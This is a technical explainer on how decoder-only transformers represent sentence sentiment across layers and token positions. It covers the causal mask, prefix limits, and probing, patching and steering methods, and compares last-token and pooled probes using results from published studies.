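# Token position and sentence-level properties in decoder-only transformers: where sentiment is represented and where steering works

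## How a decoder-only transformer processes a sentence, and how its states are read and changed

A decoder-only transformer is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models, and the GPT family uses the decoder-only kind. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a program generates text by picking a token from that distribution, appending it to the text and running the network again.

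Researchers often want to know where a transformer represents a property of the text, and whether they can change it there. Some properties belong to a single word, but others belong to a whole sentence and may not be carried by any one word. Sentiment, the favourable or unfavourable attitude that a text expresses, is convenient to study because people can label it easily and it often depends on a word late in the text. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token at each layer, so "where" means both at which layer and at which token. A token's position is its place in the sequence, and early and late positions are those nearer the start or the end of the text, whatever the layer.

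### From tokens to a prediction

A typical tokeniser splits the one-line review "The film was slow but wonderful." into seven tokens, one for each of the six words and one for the full stop. The network looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes all seven vectors through a stack of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model with 32 layers, in which each vector is 4,096 numbers long.

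Layers do not replace a token's vector. They add to it. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, and each part reads the running vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the term residual stream for this running vector. At any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have written, and what one layer writes stays available to later layers unless something actively removes it. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the residual stream of token $i$ at layer $\ell$. One layer then does this:

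$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

MLP is another name for the feed-forward network, and the formula leaves out some normalisation. The attention term takes in the vectors of tokens 1 to $i$, while the feed-forward term takes in only token $i$'s vector, so information passes between tokens only through attention.

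An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. To update token $i$, a head computes a query from that token's vector, $q_i = W_Q h_i$. For every token $j$ that it may read, it computes a key $k_j = W_K h_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V h_j$. The match between query and key sets how much weight token $j$ gets, and the value supplies the content. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

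$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(q_i^\top k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\big)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\big(q_i^\top k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\big)}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector. The second expression is the softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. A final matrix maps the output back to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream.

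The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer as a translation system with an encoder and a decoder, and put the mask in the decoder. They set the score of every forbidden pair to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. Without a mask, a network in training could predict the next token by copying it from the input.

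In an invented example, a head at the full stop gives "wonderful" a score of 2, "slow" a score of 1 and the other five tokens 0. After the softmax, "wonderful" has 49% of the weight, "slow" has 18%, and the rest have about 7% each. If one direction in the value vectors represents sentiment, with +2 for "wonderful", −1 for "slow" and 0 for everything else, the head adds about +0.8 along that direction to the residual stream at the full stop. At "slow", the same head with the same scores can attend only to the first four tokens, which do not include "wonderful". "Slow" then takes 48% of the weight, and the head adds about −0.5.

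The feed-forward network then processes each of the seven vectors separately, using the same weights at every position. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts a token's residual stream into one score per vocabulary entry, called a logit, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. When generating text, the model uses only the prediction at the last position to choose the next token. Only that position has access to the whole input, so, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* points out, it is the natural place for any computation that depends on all of it.

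Because of the mask, a token added at the end cannot change any earlier vector, so the whole review does not need to be reprocessed for each new token. Serving software runs the prompt through the network once and stores the key and value of every token at every layer. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) defines the KV cache this way. At each later step, the new token's query attends to all the cached keys and values, and the software appends one new entry per layer, as the survey *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes.

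The cache also matters for changing the model's behaviour. Keys and values are linear projections of the residual stream, so altering the stream of "The" at layer 10 changes that token's keys and values from layer 10 upward, and the changes stay in the cache. Every later token that attends to "The" uses the altered keys and values, including tokens generated long afterwards. Zhu and Zhu describe this route and a second one, in which an altered state changes a word of the output and that word becomes context for everything after it.

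### The sentiment of a word, a sentence and a reply

The review is favourable even though it contains "slow", an unfavourable word for a film. Word sentiment can therefore differ from sentence sentiment, and a method that detects one may not detect the other. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews, has human labels for every phrase, so researchers can use it to check which of the two a measurement follows.

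The vector at a word absorbs context from earlier words as it moves up through the layers, so the distinction is less tidy inside the network. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) examined 27 examples of negation, such as "Don't doubt it", in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. It measured how far the vector at the negated word pointed along a sentiment direction. At "doubt", this measure started out negative and turned positive within a few layers. Its sign flipped between the first and the tenth layer in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on how the direction was computed. The negation comes first in these phrases, but in the film review the words that counter the negative sense of "slow" come after it, so the vector at "slow" cannot absorb them.

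Input sentiment is the sentiment of the text a model has read, and output sentiment is that of the text it writes. When a model replies courteously to a furious customer, the input sentiment is negative and the output sentiment is positive. Classification tests input sentiment, as when Tigges and colleagues put a review into a prompt that ended in "Review Sentiment:" and compared the logits of "Positive" and "Negative". Free generation tests output sentiment. In another experiment, they gave GPT-2 small the opening of a glowing review and pushed its internal state in the negative direction while it continued, and the completions became increasingly negative. That result alone doesn't show whether the push made the model process the opening as less favourable or acted directly on the words to come. Reviews usually continue with the sentiment they start with, so either effect would make the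 completions more negative.

### Probing, patching and steering

A probe tests whether one can read a property from the model's vectors at a given layer and kind of token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains probing using sentiment as an example. One runs many favourable and unfavourable sentences through the model, saves a vector from each, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. To study position, one takes all the vectors from the same layer and the same kind of token. A common classifier is logistic regression, which learns a single weight vector $w$ and outputs $1/(1+e^{-w \cdot h})$ for a saved vector $h$. Its accuracy on new sentences shows how well one can read sentiment at that layer and kind of token, and $w$, scaled to length one, gives a direction that represents sentiment. The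 accuracy needs a baseline, because a probe can learn the task itself instead of finding an answer that is already present. One control is to train the same probe on randomised labels and compare its accuracy.

Activation patching and ablation test whether the model uses the information in its internal vectors. Patching requires two prompts of the same length and format that differ only in the words that set the sentiment, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves its vectors, then runs the second, replacing the vector at one layer and position with the corresponding saved one. If the output moves towards the answer for the first prompt, that vector mattered. The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. Ablation removes information by replacing a vector with zeros or with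 its average over a dataset. Directional ablation removes only the component of a vector $h$ along a unit vector $u$, by replacing $h$ with $h - (h \cdot u)\,u$. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can put the network into a state that no ordinary text would produce, in which case the damage is weak evidence about the vector's normal role. Later components can also compensate for a missing one, so a null result does not prove that the model wasn't using the vector.

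Steering tests whether a change at some place changes the output. The experimenter adds a vector to the residual stream during the run, $h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha r$, where $r$ is the steering vector and the number $\alpha$ sets the strength and the sign. A common way to obtain $r$ is the difference in means, the average vector over a set $P$ of positive examples minus the average over a set $N$ of negative ones:

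$$r = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h_x \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h_x$$

All the vectors come from one fixed layer and one fixed token position, called the extraction position. The injection position is the token or tokens to which the experimenter later adds $r$, and it can differ from the extraction position. Steering is a rougher intervention than patching, because a patched vector is one the network produced for another sentence, whereas a large $\alpha$ can push the stream to a state that no sentence would produce. Tigges and colleagues were wary of their own steering result for this reason, but they were reassured because the completions changed smoothly and their patching experiments agreed.

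### Why success with one tool does not carry over to the next

A probe establishes a correlation between vectors and labels. Later layers may never use the direction that the probe relies on, which could be a by-product of some other computation. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that a linear probe can often decode properties such as sentiment and emotion, but that successful decoding does not imply control over behaviour.

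*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) trained probes that could use only the directions along which a change has the largest downstream effect. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering with these probes improved by a median of 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. So an ordinary probe puts part of its weight on directions that help it classify but have little downstream effect when changed.

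The best direction for reading can be a poor one for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in experiments on conflicting instructions. Steering with the direction that separated the classes most cleanly scored only 0.156 on the paper's measure of success and also caused refusals and repetition. An average of four probes, one for each kind of conflict, scored 0.530. Automatic scoring can be misleading, however, since one setting in the same experiments received a raw score of 0.276 although 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops.

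Evidence that the model uses a state is stronger than a probe's accuracy, but it does not guarantee that changing the state will have the intended effect. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared causal tracing, a form of patching that locates where a model recalls a fact, with the success of edits to the model's weights. The tracing results explained at most 3.2% of the variance in edit success beyond what the choice of layer explained. That figure does not carry over to steering, which leaves the weights alone, but it shows that the place where information passes through need not be the place where a change works. Successful steering also does not prove that the model ordinarily uses the steered direction, since a strong enough push along an unused direction might still alter the output.

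How well a concept can be read from a model's states still partly predicts how well it can be steered. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored concepts by their "linear accessibility" and found rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91, across five models, between a concept's peak score and the largest steering effect. The paper attributes this to the model's roughly linear final readout, which makes the effect of an added vector depend on how the unembedding matrix transforms it. Difference-in-means steering can therefore fail on a concept that is present but encoded nonlinearly. These correlations help predict which concepts will respond to steering, but the link can disappear across individual cases within one task. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which studied language models' failures on medical questions, found no correlation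 (r = −0.002) between a probe's confidence about a case and the effect of steering on it.

A researcher studying sentiment has to choose which token positions to read and which to change. To read the overall sentiment of "The film was slow but wonderful.", she would look at "wonderful" or a later token, because the vectors at earlier tokens are computed without that word. To change what the model does next, she could add a vector at the same position or at "The", from which every later token can pick up the change through attention.

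## What each token position can know about the whole sentence

Extra layers let information travel through intermediate tokens, but only towards the end of the text, so they cannot carry information about the word "wonderful" back to the review's first five tokens. This limit is exact and holds whatever weights the model has learned, so a researcher cannot use the vectors at some positions to determine how the sentence ends.

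### A vector depends only on its prefix

At every layer $\ell$ and position $i$, the residual stream $h_i^{(\ell)}$ depends only on the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_i$. This follows by induction over the layers.

Before the first layer, $h_i^{(0)}$ is the embedding of $x_i$, plus a vector for position $i$ in some models. Neither depends on later tokens, so the claim holds at layer 0.

Suppose the claim holds at layer $\ell$ for every position. The mask restricts attention at position $i$ to $h_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, h_i^{(\ell)}$. Each of these $h_j^{(\ell)}$ depends only on $x_1, \dots, x_j$, which are all among the first $i$ tokens because $j \le i$. The attention output therefore depends only on $x_1, \dots, x_i$, and so does its sum with $h_i^{(\ell)}$. The feed-forward network takes that sum as its only input, so $h_i^{(\ell+1)}$ depends on the same tokens and the claim holds at layer $\ell+1$.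 Normalisation acts on one token's vector at a time, so it adds no dependence on other tokens. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, state the one-layer version of this fact, and the induction extends it to every layer.

Two sentences with the same first $k$ tokens therefore have identical vectors at those tokens at every layer, apart from rounding error. If "dreadful" replaces "wonderful" in the review, the vectors at "The", "film", "was", "slow" and "but" stay the same. A probe at any of those tokens gives the same output for both sentences, and patching any of those vectors from one run into the other has no effect.

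The consequence for steering vectors is just as strict. Take $M$ pairs of sentences, one positive and one negative, where the two members of each pair share their first $k$ tokens. For any position $i \le k$, the difference in means is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(h_i(x_m^{+}) - h_i(x_m^{-})\Big) = 0,$$

because every term in the sum is zero. The pairs may have different openings from one another. The sentences need not even come in pairs, as long as each opening occurs equally often among the positives and the negatives. If the openings don't match in this way, $r_i$ will usually be nonzero, but it then reflects differences between the openings, some of them accidental. Should the favourable reviews happen to start with "This" more often, the difference at the first token will partly encode the word "This".

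The extreme case is the fixed marker that many models place at the start of every text. This marker can attend only to itself, and Lee (2025) points out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers through the Lens of Graph Neural Networks* that no other token updates it. Its vector at a given layer is the same for every sentence and so carries no information about any of them. The same is true of any fixed run of tokens that a chat format puts before the user's text.

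### An early position can hold a forecast

A vector computed from only the start of a sentence can still help predict the end. Suppose half the reviews in a collection begin "The film was fun, and" and the other half begin "The film was dull, and". Suppose also that 80% of the first group and 20% of the second are positive. Positive and negative reviews are then equally common overall, so the sentiment of a random review has an entropy of 1 bit.

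The best possible probe at the end of the prefix answers "positive" after "fun, and" and "negative" after "dull, and". It is right 80% of the time. The uncertainty that remains once one has read the prefix is

$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits},$$

so the prefix supplies about 0.28 of the 1 bit. No layer and no kind of probe can beat these figures on this collection, since the vector at "and" is a function of the prefix and cannot contain more about the ending than the prefix does. At "The film was", which all the reviews share, the best accuracy is 50% and the information is zero.

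A difference in means taken at "and" would be nonzero in this collection. Four fifths of the positive reviews have the "fun" opening and one fifth the "dull" one, and the proportions are reversed among the negatives, so

$$r = (0.8\,h_{\text{fun}} + 0.2\,h_{\text{dull}}) - (0.2\,h_{\text{fun}} + 0.8\,h_{\text{dull}}) = 0.6\,(h_{\text{fun}} - h_{\text{dull}}).$$

The direction is the contrast between the two openings, and the endings affect only the factor of 0.6. If each opening led to a positive review half the time, the factor would fall to zero and the probe's accuracy to 50%. Rebalancing the collection this way is therefore a good test of whether a high score at an early position comes from anything more than a predictable opening.

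Training may lead a language model to compute forecasts of this kind. "Fun, and" makes favourable words more likely to come next, and training rewards the model for assigning them higher probability. Training also adjusts the states at early tokens to improve predictions at later tokens, which draw on those states through attention. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (Lee and Clark, 2026) mentions earlier evidence that models may plan ahead in this way. The prefix argument sets only an upper limit on what a state can encode about the sentence, so whether a given model holds a forecast of sentiment at a given token has to be tested empirically.

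### Why the last position need not be the best place to read

By the last token the whole sentence is available, and in the example the ceiling has risen to the full 1 bit. Ceilings never fall from one token to the next, because a longer prefix contains the shorter one. The vectors carry no such guarantee. Writing $S$ for the sentiment, $I$ for mutual information and $n$ for the number of tokens,

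$$I\big(S; h_i^{(\ell)}\big) \;\le\; I\big(S; x_{1:i}\big) \;\le\; I\big(S; x_{1:n}\big),$$

and a vector can lie anywhere below its own ceiling. The state at a late token can therefore hold less about sentiment than the state at an earlier one.

A model can still predict text well with such a gap. Suppose the review goes on "It was directed by Steven". The state at "Steven" has to favour a surname as the next token, and later positions can still attend to "wonderful" if their predictions depend on the sentiment. A faint trace of the sentiment may survive at "Steven", but a simple probe might not detect it.

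Sometimes the final token's vector loses almost all trace of a difference between two inputs. Barbero and colleagues prove that a sequence and the same sequence with its last token repeated once more can have final-token vectors that become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows longer. The proof assumes that the influence of position information fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, an open Google model, the difference between the vectors for two such strings of ones came close to the limit of machine precision at a length of about 50. Once the difference falls below that limit, the model cannot respond differently to the two inputs. Putting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart. Strings of identical digits are very different from film reviews, so the experiment shows only that the loss can happen.

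Research on embeddings provides evidence from ordinary text. An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, and texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that are close together. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) tested final-layer vectors from Mistral-7B, a decoder-only model, on part of the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). Averaging the vectors of all the tokens scored 45.88 out of 100, while using the last token's vector alone scored 32.52, even though only that token could draw on the entire text. In a separate test with synthetic sentences, last-token vectors did well on the original sentences but badly when each sentence had one random token added to the end.

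The last token's deficit depends on the task. It is large where the benchmark compares vectors directly, with the last token scoring 2.60 against the average's 20.35 on retrieval, and 33.97 against 56.97 on sentence similarity. On classification, where MTEB trains a logistic regression on the vectors, the last token scored 58.23 and the average 58.21. A trained probe could evidently extract the relevant information from the last token's vector, even though unrelated content dominated the raw distances between vectors. The classification scores are the relevant ones for probing sentiment.

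The information in the last token's vector also depends on what the model has to predict from it. Springer and colleagues tried an earlier method that prompts the model to summarise the text in a single word and takes the last token's vector. This raised the score from 32.52 to 54.96 without changing the weights, though the result depended heavily on the prompt's exact wording. The classification prompt that ended in "Review Sentiment:" has the same effect by design, since the next token has to be the sentiment.

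### Early tokens have more routes to the prediction

Later tokens can draw on more of the sentence, but earlier tokens have more ways to affect the rest of it. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the causal mask as a directed graph, with an arrow from token $j$ to token $i$ wherever $i$ may attend to $j$. In each layer, information can follow one arrow or stay where it is. Only the first token has a path to every other token in the text.

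One can count the routes. With $L$ layers and $n$ tokens, the number of ways to get from token $i$ at the bottom of the network to token $n$ at the top is

$$\binom{n-i+L-1}{L-1}.$$

In a 32-layer model, "The" in the seven-token review has 2,324,784 routes to the state at the full stop. "Wonderful" has 32, because its information can move to the next position at any one of the layers. The full stop has one route, which remains at the same position through every layer.

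A route matters only as much as the attention weights along it allow. Lee and Clark bound the sensitivity of a later token $d$ to an earlier token $s$, where $r$ layers separate the two states:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial h_d^{(\ell+r)}}{\partial h_s^{(\ell)}}\right\| \;\le\; C^{r}\left(\prod_{t=0}^{r-1}\big(I + A^{(\ell+t)}\big)\right)_{ds}$$

The left side measures how much a small change at $s$ can alter the vector at $d$. On the right, $A$ is the matrix of attention weights at each layer, $I$ is the identity matrix, which accounts for the residual stream, and $C$ is a constant. Multiplying out the product gives one term for every route, weighted by the attention along it. Barbero and colleagues derive a similar bound by treating the attention weights as fixed and replacing normalisation with constants. Both results are upper bounds, so a token with only weak routes must have little influence,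 but a token with millions of routes may have little influence too.

Lee and Clark distinguish the direct route, where $d$ attends to $s$, from the indirect routes, which they call the runway. The full stop can attend weakly to "slow" and still receive information from it through "but" or "wonderful", whose vectors already contain some of that information. The full stop can attend more or less to "wonderful", but it cannot separate out the part that came from "slow". A change made at an early token can reach later positions by the same two kinds of route.

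All the routes end in one vector of fixed size, however long the text. Researchers who study graph neural networks, which pass information along the edges of a graph, call the loss from fitting too much information into one such vector over-squashing. Lee writes that the last token "has only one chance to refine its representation", which is loose, since every layer updates it, but there are no later tokens to carry its content by other routes. Barbero and colleagues link over-squashing to a failure in Google's Gemini 1.5. They asked it for the last element of a string of ones that ended in a zero, and at about 300 elements it began to answer "one". It did considerably better when asked for the first element of a string that began with the zero. A hint to check carefully also helped, so the structure of the routes between tokens is only part of the explanation.

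Wu and colleagues prove that in networks made only of attention layers, without residual connections, the context of every token converges on the first token as the number of layers grows. Softmax never assigns a weight of exactly zero, so each layer passes a little more of the first token's content to later tokens, while later tokens never affect the first. The theorem does not show that early tokens dominate in standard transformers, because those have residual connections, which greatly affect the result.

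If each token in a three-token sentence spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, then after one layer the last token draws a third of its content from each of the three. After ten layers of pure attention, 99.8% of its content comes from the first token. If each layer instead keeps 90% of a token's old vector and takes 10% from attention, as a rough stand-in for the residual stream, then after ten layers the last token draws about 30% from the first token, 19% from the second and 50% from itself.

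Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, find much the same shape in real models. They estimated the mixing proportion at each layer from the sizes of the attention output and the residual stream, and used it to predict how much each input token influences the final position. They then measured that influence, mainly by calculating how sensitive the predicted token's probability was to a small change in each input embedding. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between prediction and measurement was 0.09 of the text's length, compared with 0.62 for predictions from attention alone and 0.60 for predictions that assumed every layer keeps a fixed half of each vector.

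The profiles they measured were broad and often U-shaped, with more influence at both ends of the text than in the middle. Because the attention-only prediction puts nearly all the influence on the first token, the figure of 0.62 implies that the measured influence lies, on average, about 62% of the way through the text. These are averages over general text, 256 tokens long in the main experiments, and they don't isolate influence on sentiment. They are still good evidence that an early token's many routes do not make it the most influential one.

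Attention weights can mislead in the same direction. Models often give the first few tokens a large share of attention, whatever those tokens mean. Lee cites work that found that such tokens have unusually small value vectors, so they contribute little content despite the attention they receive.

### Models in which early tokens can draw on the whole sentence

Each token in a decoder-only model is limited to information from its prefix because of the causal mask. BERT, an encoder trained to fill in hidden words, has no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other. It places a special classification token at the start of the input, and developers commonly train a classifier on that token's final vector. In a decoder-only model, that vector would be the same for every input, because the first token can attend only to itself.

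If a sentence appears twice in a causal model's input, every vector in the second copy can depend on the whole sentence. Springer and colleagues prompt the model to rewrite a sentence, supply the same sentence again as the rewritten version, and average the vectors over the second copy only. They call the results echo embeddings. The prefix result still holds, since the second "The" comes after the first "wonderful" and its vector can therefore depend on that word.

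To check that the second copy uses this information, the experimenters built sentences with a shared opening. For example, an ordinary embedding has identical vectors for "She loves summer" in "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings". The experimenters took echo embeddings from the shared opening alone and compared them across sentences. The embeddings were typically more similar when the endings were paraphrases than when they differed in meaning, and information about the endings can only have come from the first copy.

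On the benchmark, repeating the text raised Mistral-7B's score from 45.88 to 55.07 and Llama-2-13B's from 45.15 to 55.60, but it also doubled the input length. Further training of Mistral-7B for the embedding task nearly closed the gap. On the full English benchmark, last-token vectors then scored 63.98 without repetition and 64.68 with it, while a version trained without the mask scored 64.23. Springer and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two possible reasons for the remaining difference. The last token may still be affected indirectly because it draws on the vectors of earlier tokens, which the model computed without the rest of the sentence. Training may also start from a worse point when the untrained last-token vectors are poor.

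BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2Vec*, remove the mask instead. They then train the model briefly to fill in hidden words, so that it learns to use the tokens on the right. In a final, contrastive stage, they run each sentence through the network twice with different random units switched off, and train the model to bring the two resulting vectors together and push those of other sentences away. They scored each stage on all 56 datasets of the benchmark and compared it with their own run of echo embeddings:

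| Set-up | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mask, text given once | 42.46 | 43.98 |
| Causal mask, text repeated | 50.26 | 45.32 |
| Mask removed, no training | 46.86 | 30.56 |
| Mask removed, trained on hidden words | 49.43 | 48.84 |
| Contrastive training added | 56.80 | 56.23 |

Removing the mask from Llama-3-8B without retraining it lowered its score by more than 13 points. Its weights had been trained without information from later tokens, and giving early positions access to the whole sentence made their vectors worse. Mistral-7B was an exception and improved without retraining. After the training on hidden words, both models beat their causal versions, by about 7 and 5 points. The remaining gains came from the contrastive stage and have little to do with the mask, since that stage also raised BERT's score from 38.33 to 45.45. BERT started below both causal models in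 the table. Those models are far larger, but the comparison shows that access to the whole sentence doesn't guarantee a good representation of it.

Removing the causal mask can also change where steering vectors are found. Masked diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked tokens, have no such mask. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin et al., 2025) found usable directions in these models at tokens before the user's instruction, where causal models typically have none.

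## Measuring sentiment at each position with probes

A token's vector can hold only as much information about the whole sentence's sentiment as the tokens up to that position provide, and a probe's accuracy gives a lower bound on how much it does hold. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, the sentiment label carries 1 bit of information. A probe that classifies 90% of new reviews correctly leaves at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the vectors carry at least 0.53 bits about the label. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the information is missing, because another kind of probe may do better on the same vectors. For example, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* that a probe with one hidden layer classified emotions considerably better than a linear probe in the early layers of Meta's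 Llama 3.2 1B.

### Training a probe for each layer and position

The researcher starts with sentences that people have labelled, half positive and half negative, and divides them into training, selection and test sets. Related texts have to go in the same set. If "The film was slow but wonderful." is in the training set, a version with "play" instead of "film" should not be in the test set, because the probe could classify it correctly just from training on a nearly identical sentence.

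Next she decides which tokens to compare. The fifth token of the seven-token review is "but", close to the end, while the fifth token of a 40-token review is still part of its opening. Counting from the end avoids this mismatch, since the model has always read the whole review by position −1. She can also choose tokens by role, such as the final full stop or the first comma. This keeps the token itself the same, which helps because the vectors at a full stop and at a noun differ for reasons unrelated to sentiment. Every point on the plot should come from the same reviews, whichever method she uses. Only long reviews have a token at −40, and if long reviews are harder to classify, the curve will dip there for that reason alone.

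She then trains one probe for each layer and position, which makes 160 probes for 32 layers and five positions. Instead of fitting a logistic regression, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compute a linear probe directly from the class averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$:

$$w \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how widely examples of the same class spread in each direction, and the formula gives less weight to directions with more spread. When $\lambda$ is very large, the correction disappears and $w$ becomes the difference in means. The correction makes probes much better at reading sentiment and truthfulness, as Sadeghi and Becker found in three models. They measured the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for a useless probe. The best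 corrected probes reached 0.96 to 0.98, while the plain difference in means reached 0.60 to 0.89. Someone who scores positions with a difference in means, perhaps because she plans to steer with it, could therefore wrongly conclude that a position holds little information about sentiment.

The last step is to score every probe on new sentences and plot accuracy against position, with one curve per layer. The highest point on this plot tends to overstate that probe's true accuracy. With 1,000 test reviews, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point, and the best of 160 equally good and independent probes would score about two and a half points above its true accuracy. Neighbouring layers and positions give similar scores, so the real bias is smaller, but it can easily exceed the differences between positions that the probes are meant to measure. Choosing the layer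 and position on the selection set and reporting the accuracy on the test set avoids this bias.

### The last token against pooled vectors

Most published comparisons compare the last token with some pool of all the tokens, instead of measuring accuracy at each token. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis et al., 2025) probed instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. It used film reviews from SST-2 (the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank), IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, as well as Emotion, a collection of short texts with six labels such as joy and anger. The review training sets had roughly 7,000 to 8,500 reviews each, and the test sets had 1,821, 7,000 and 1,066 respectively. Of the 12 classifier types tested on the last token's vector, support vector machines and logistic regression did best on the reviews, with about 90% accuracy in the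 middle layers of all three models.

Sadeghi and Becker found a similar pattern across layers. One eighth of the way up the network, their last-token sentiment probes had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.92, depending on the model. By three eighths, it had reached 0.96 to 0.98, and it changed little after that. Attention evidently takes several layers to gather the sentiment of the earlier words at the last token.

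Di Palma and colleagues then replaced the last token's vector with five kinds of pooled vector and trained new probes on each. Mean pooling averages the vectors of all the tokens. Max and min pooling take the largest or smallest value of each vector entry across the tokens, and concatenation joins the mean, max and min into one vector three times as long. The fifth method is called attention pooling, although it neither uses the model's attention heads nor learns any weights. It is a weighted average in which a token counts for more when the entries of its vector have a higher mean. The table gives the accuracy of the best last-token probe, followed by that of the best pooled probe, in per cent:

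| Collection | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.52 / 94.50 | 95.22 / 95.94 | 95.33 / 96.05 |
| IMDB | 90.09 / 94.00 | 91.77 / 95.23 | 92.73 / 95.79 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.89 / 89.39 | 89.49 / 90.90 | 91.83 / 92.03 |
| Emotion | 68.30 / 78.80 | 69.40 / 82.20 | 68.85 / 86.85 |

Pooling scores higher than the last token in every comparison, but some of the margins are tiny. For the 8B model on Rotten Tomatoes, the gap is two reviews out of 1,066. The pooled score is also the best of five methods, while the last-token score comes from only one, so the pooled score is more likely to be high by chance. But on IMDB the gap is 3 to 4 points on 7,000 test reviews, which is too large to be luck. IMDB has the longest texts of the four collections, and the last token of a long review may be many sentences away from the verdict.

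The gap on Emotion is far larger and probably has a different cause. For the 8B model, the best pooled probe used the lowest layer, where each token's vector contains very little context. Pooling these vectors produces something close to a list of the words in the text. If a word like "furious" is usually enough to identify the label, the probe needs only that list, which the last token's vector in the lowest layer cannot contain. So the 18-point advantage is poor evidence that earlier tokens represent the emotion of the whole sentence.

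Sadeghi and Becker seem to contradict these results. They compared the last token with max and mean pooling in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested sentiment on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, and truthfulness on true and false answers to questions. The last token was significantly better in 8 of the 12 comparisons and never significantly worse.

Much of the conflict comes from Sadeghi and Becker's use of max pooling on scores rather than vectors. They fitted a probe to last-token vectors, used it to score every token of a new text and kept the highest score. This lowered AUROC by 0.04 to 0.08 on sentiment and 0.05 to 0.10 on truthfulness, and it accounts for six of the last token's eight wins. There are two reasons to expect this drop. Vectors in the middle of a text have different averages and a different spread from those at the end, so a direction fitted at the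 end may not work in the middle. The maximum is also a poor summary of a mixed review. In "The trailer was lovely, but the film was dreadful.", the highest score may well come from "lovely", which would make a negative review look positive. Di Palma and colleagues avoided the first problem by training their probes on the pooled vectors. Sadeghi and Becker did not try a probe trained on vectors from all positions, and they say the drop isn't evidence against such a probe.

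For mean pooling they did fit the probe again, to the averaged vectors, and there the two papers agree fairly well about sentiment. The average scored slightly higher than the last token in all three models, by 0.006 to 0.015, although none of the differences survived correction for multiple comparisons. The last token was already at 0.97 to 0.98, and the final comparison used only about 500 reviews, so a small real advantage could easily have gone undetected. On truthfulness the average was worse, significantly so in two of the three models. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that a review expresses its sentiment throughout, so that averaging does no harm. A linear probe makes this easy to see, because the score of the average vector is the average of the token scores:

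$$w^\top \bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w^\top h_t$$

Averaging over all $T$ tokens reduces noise if most of them indicate the same sentiment, but it weakens the signal if only the last few encode the sentence's sentiment.

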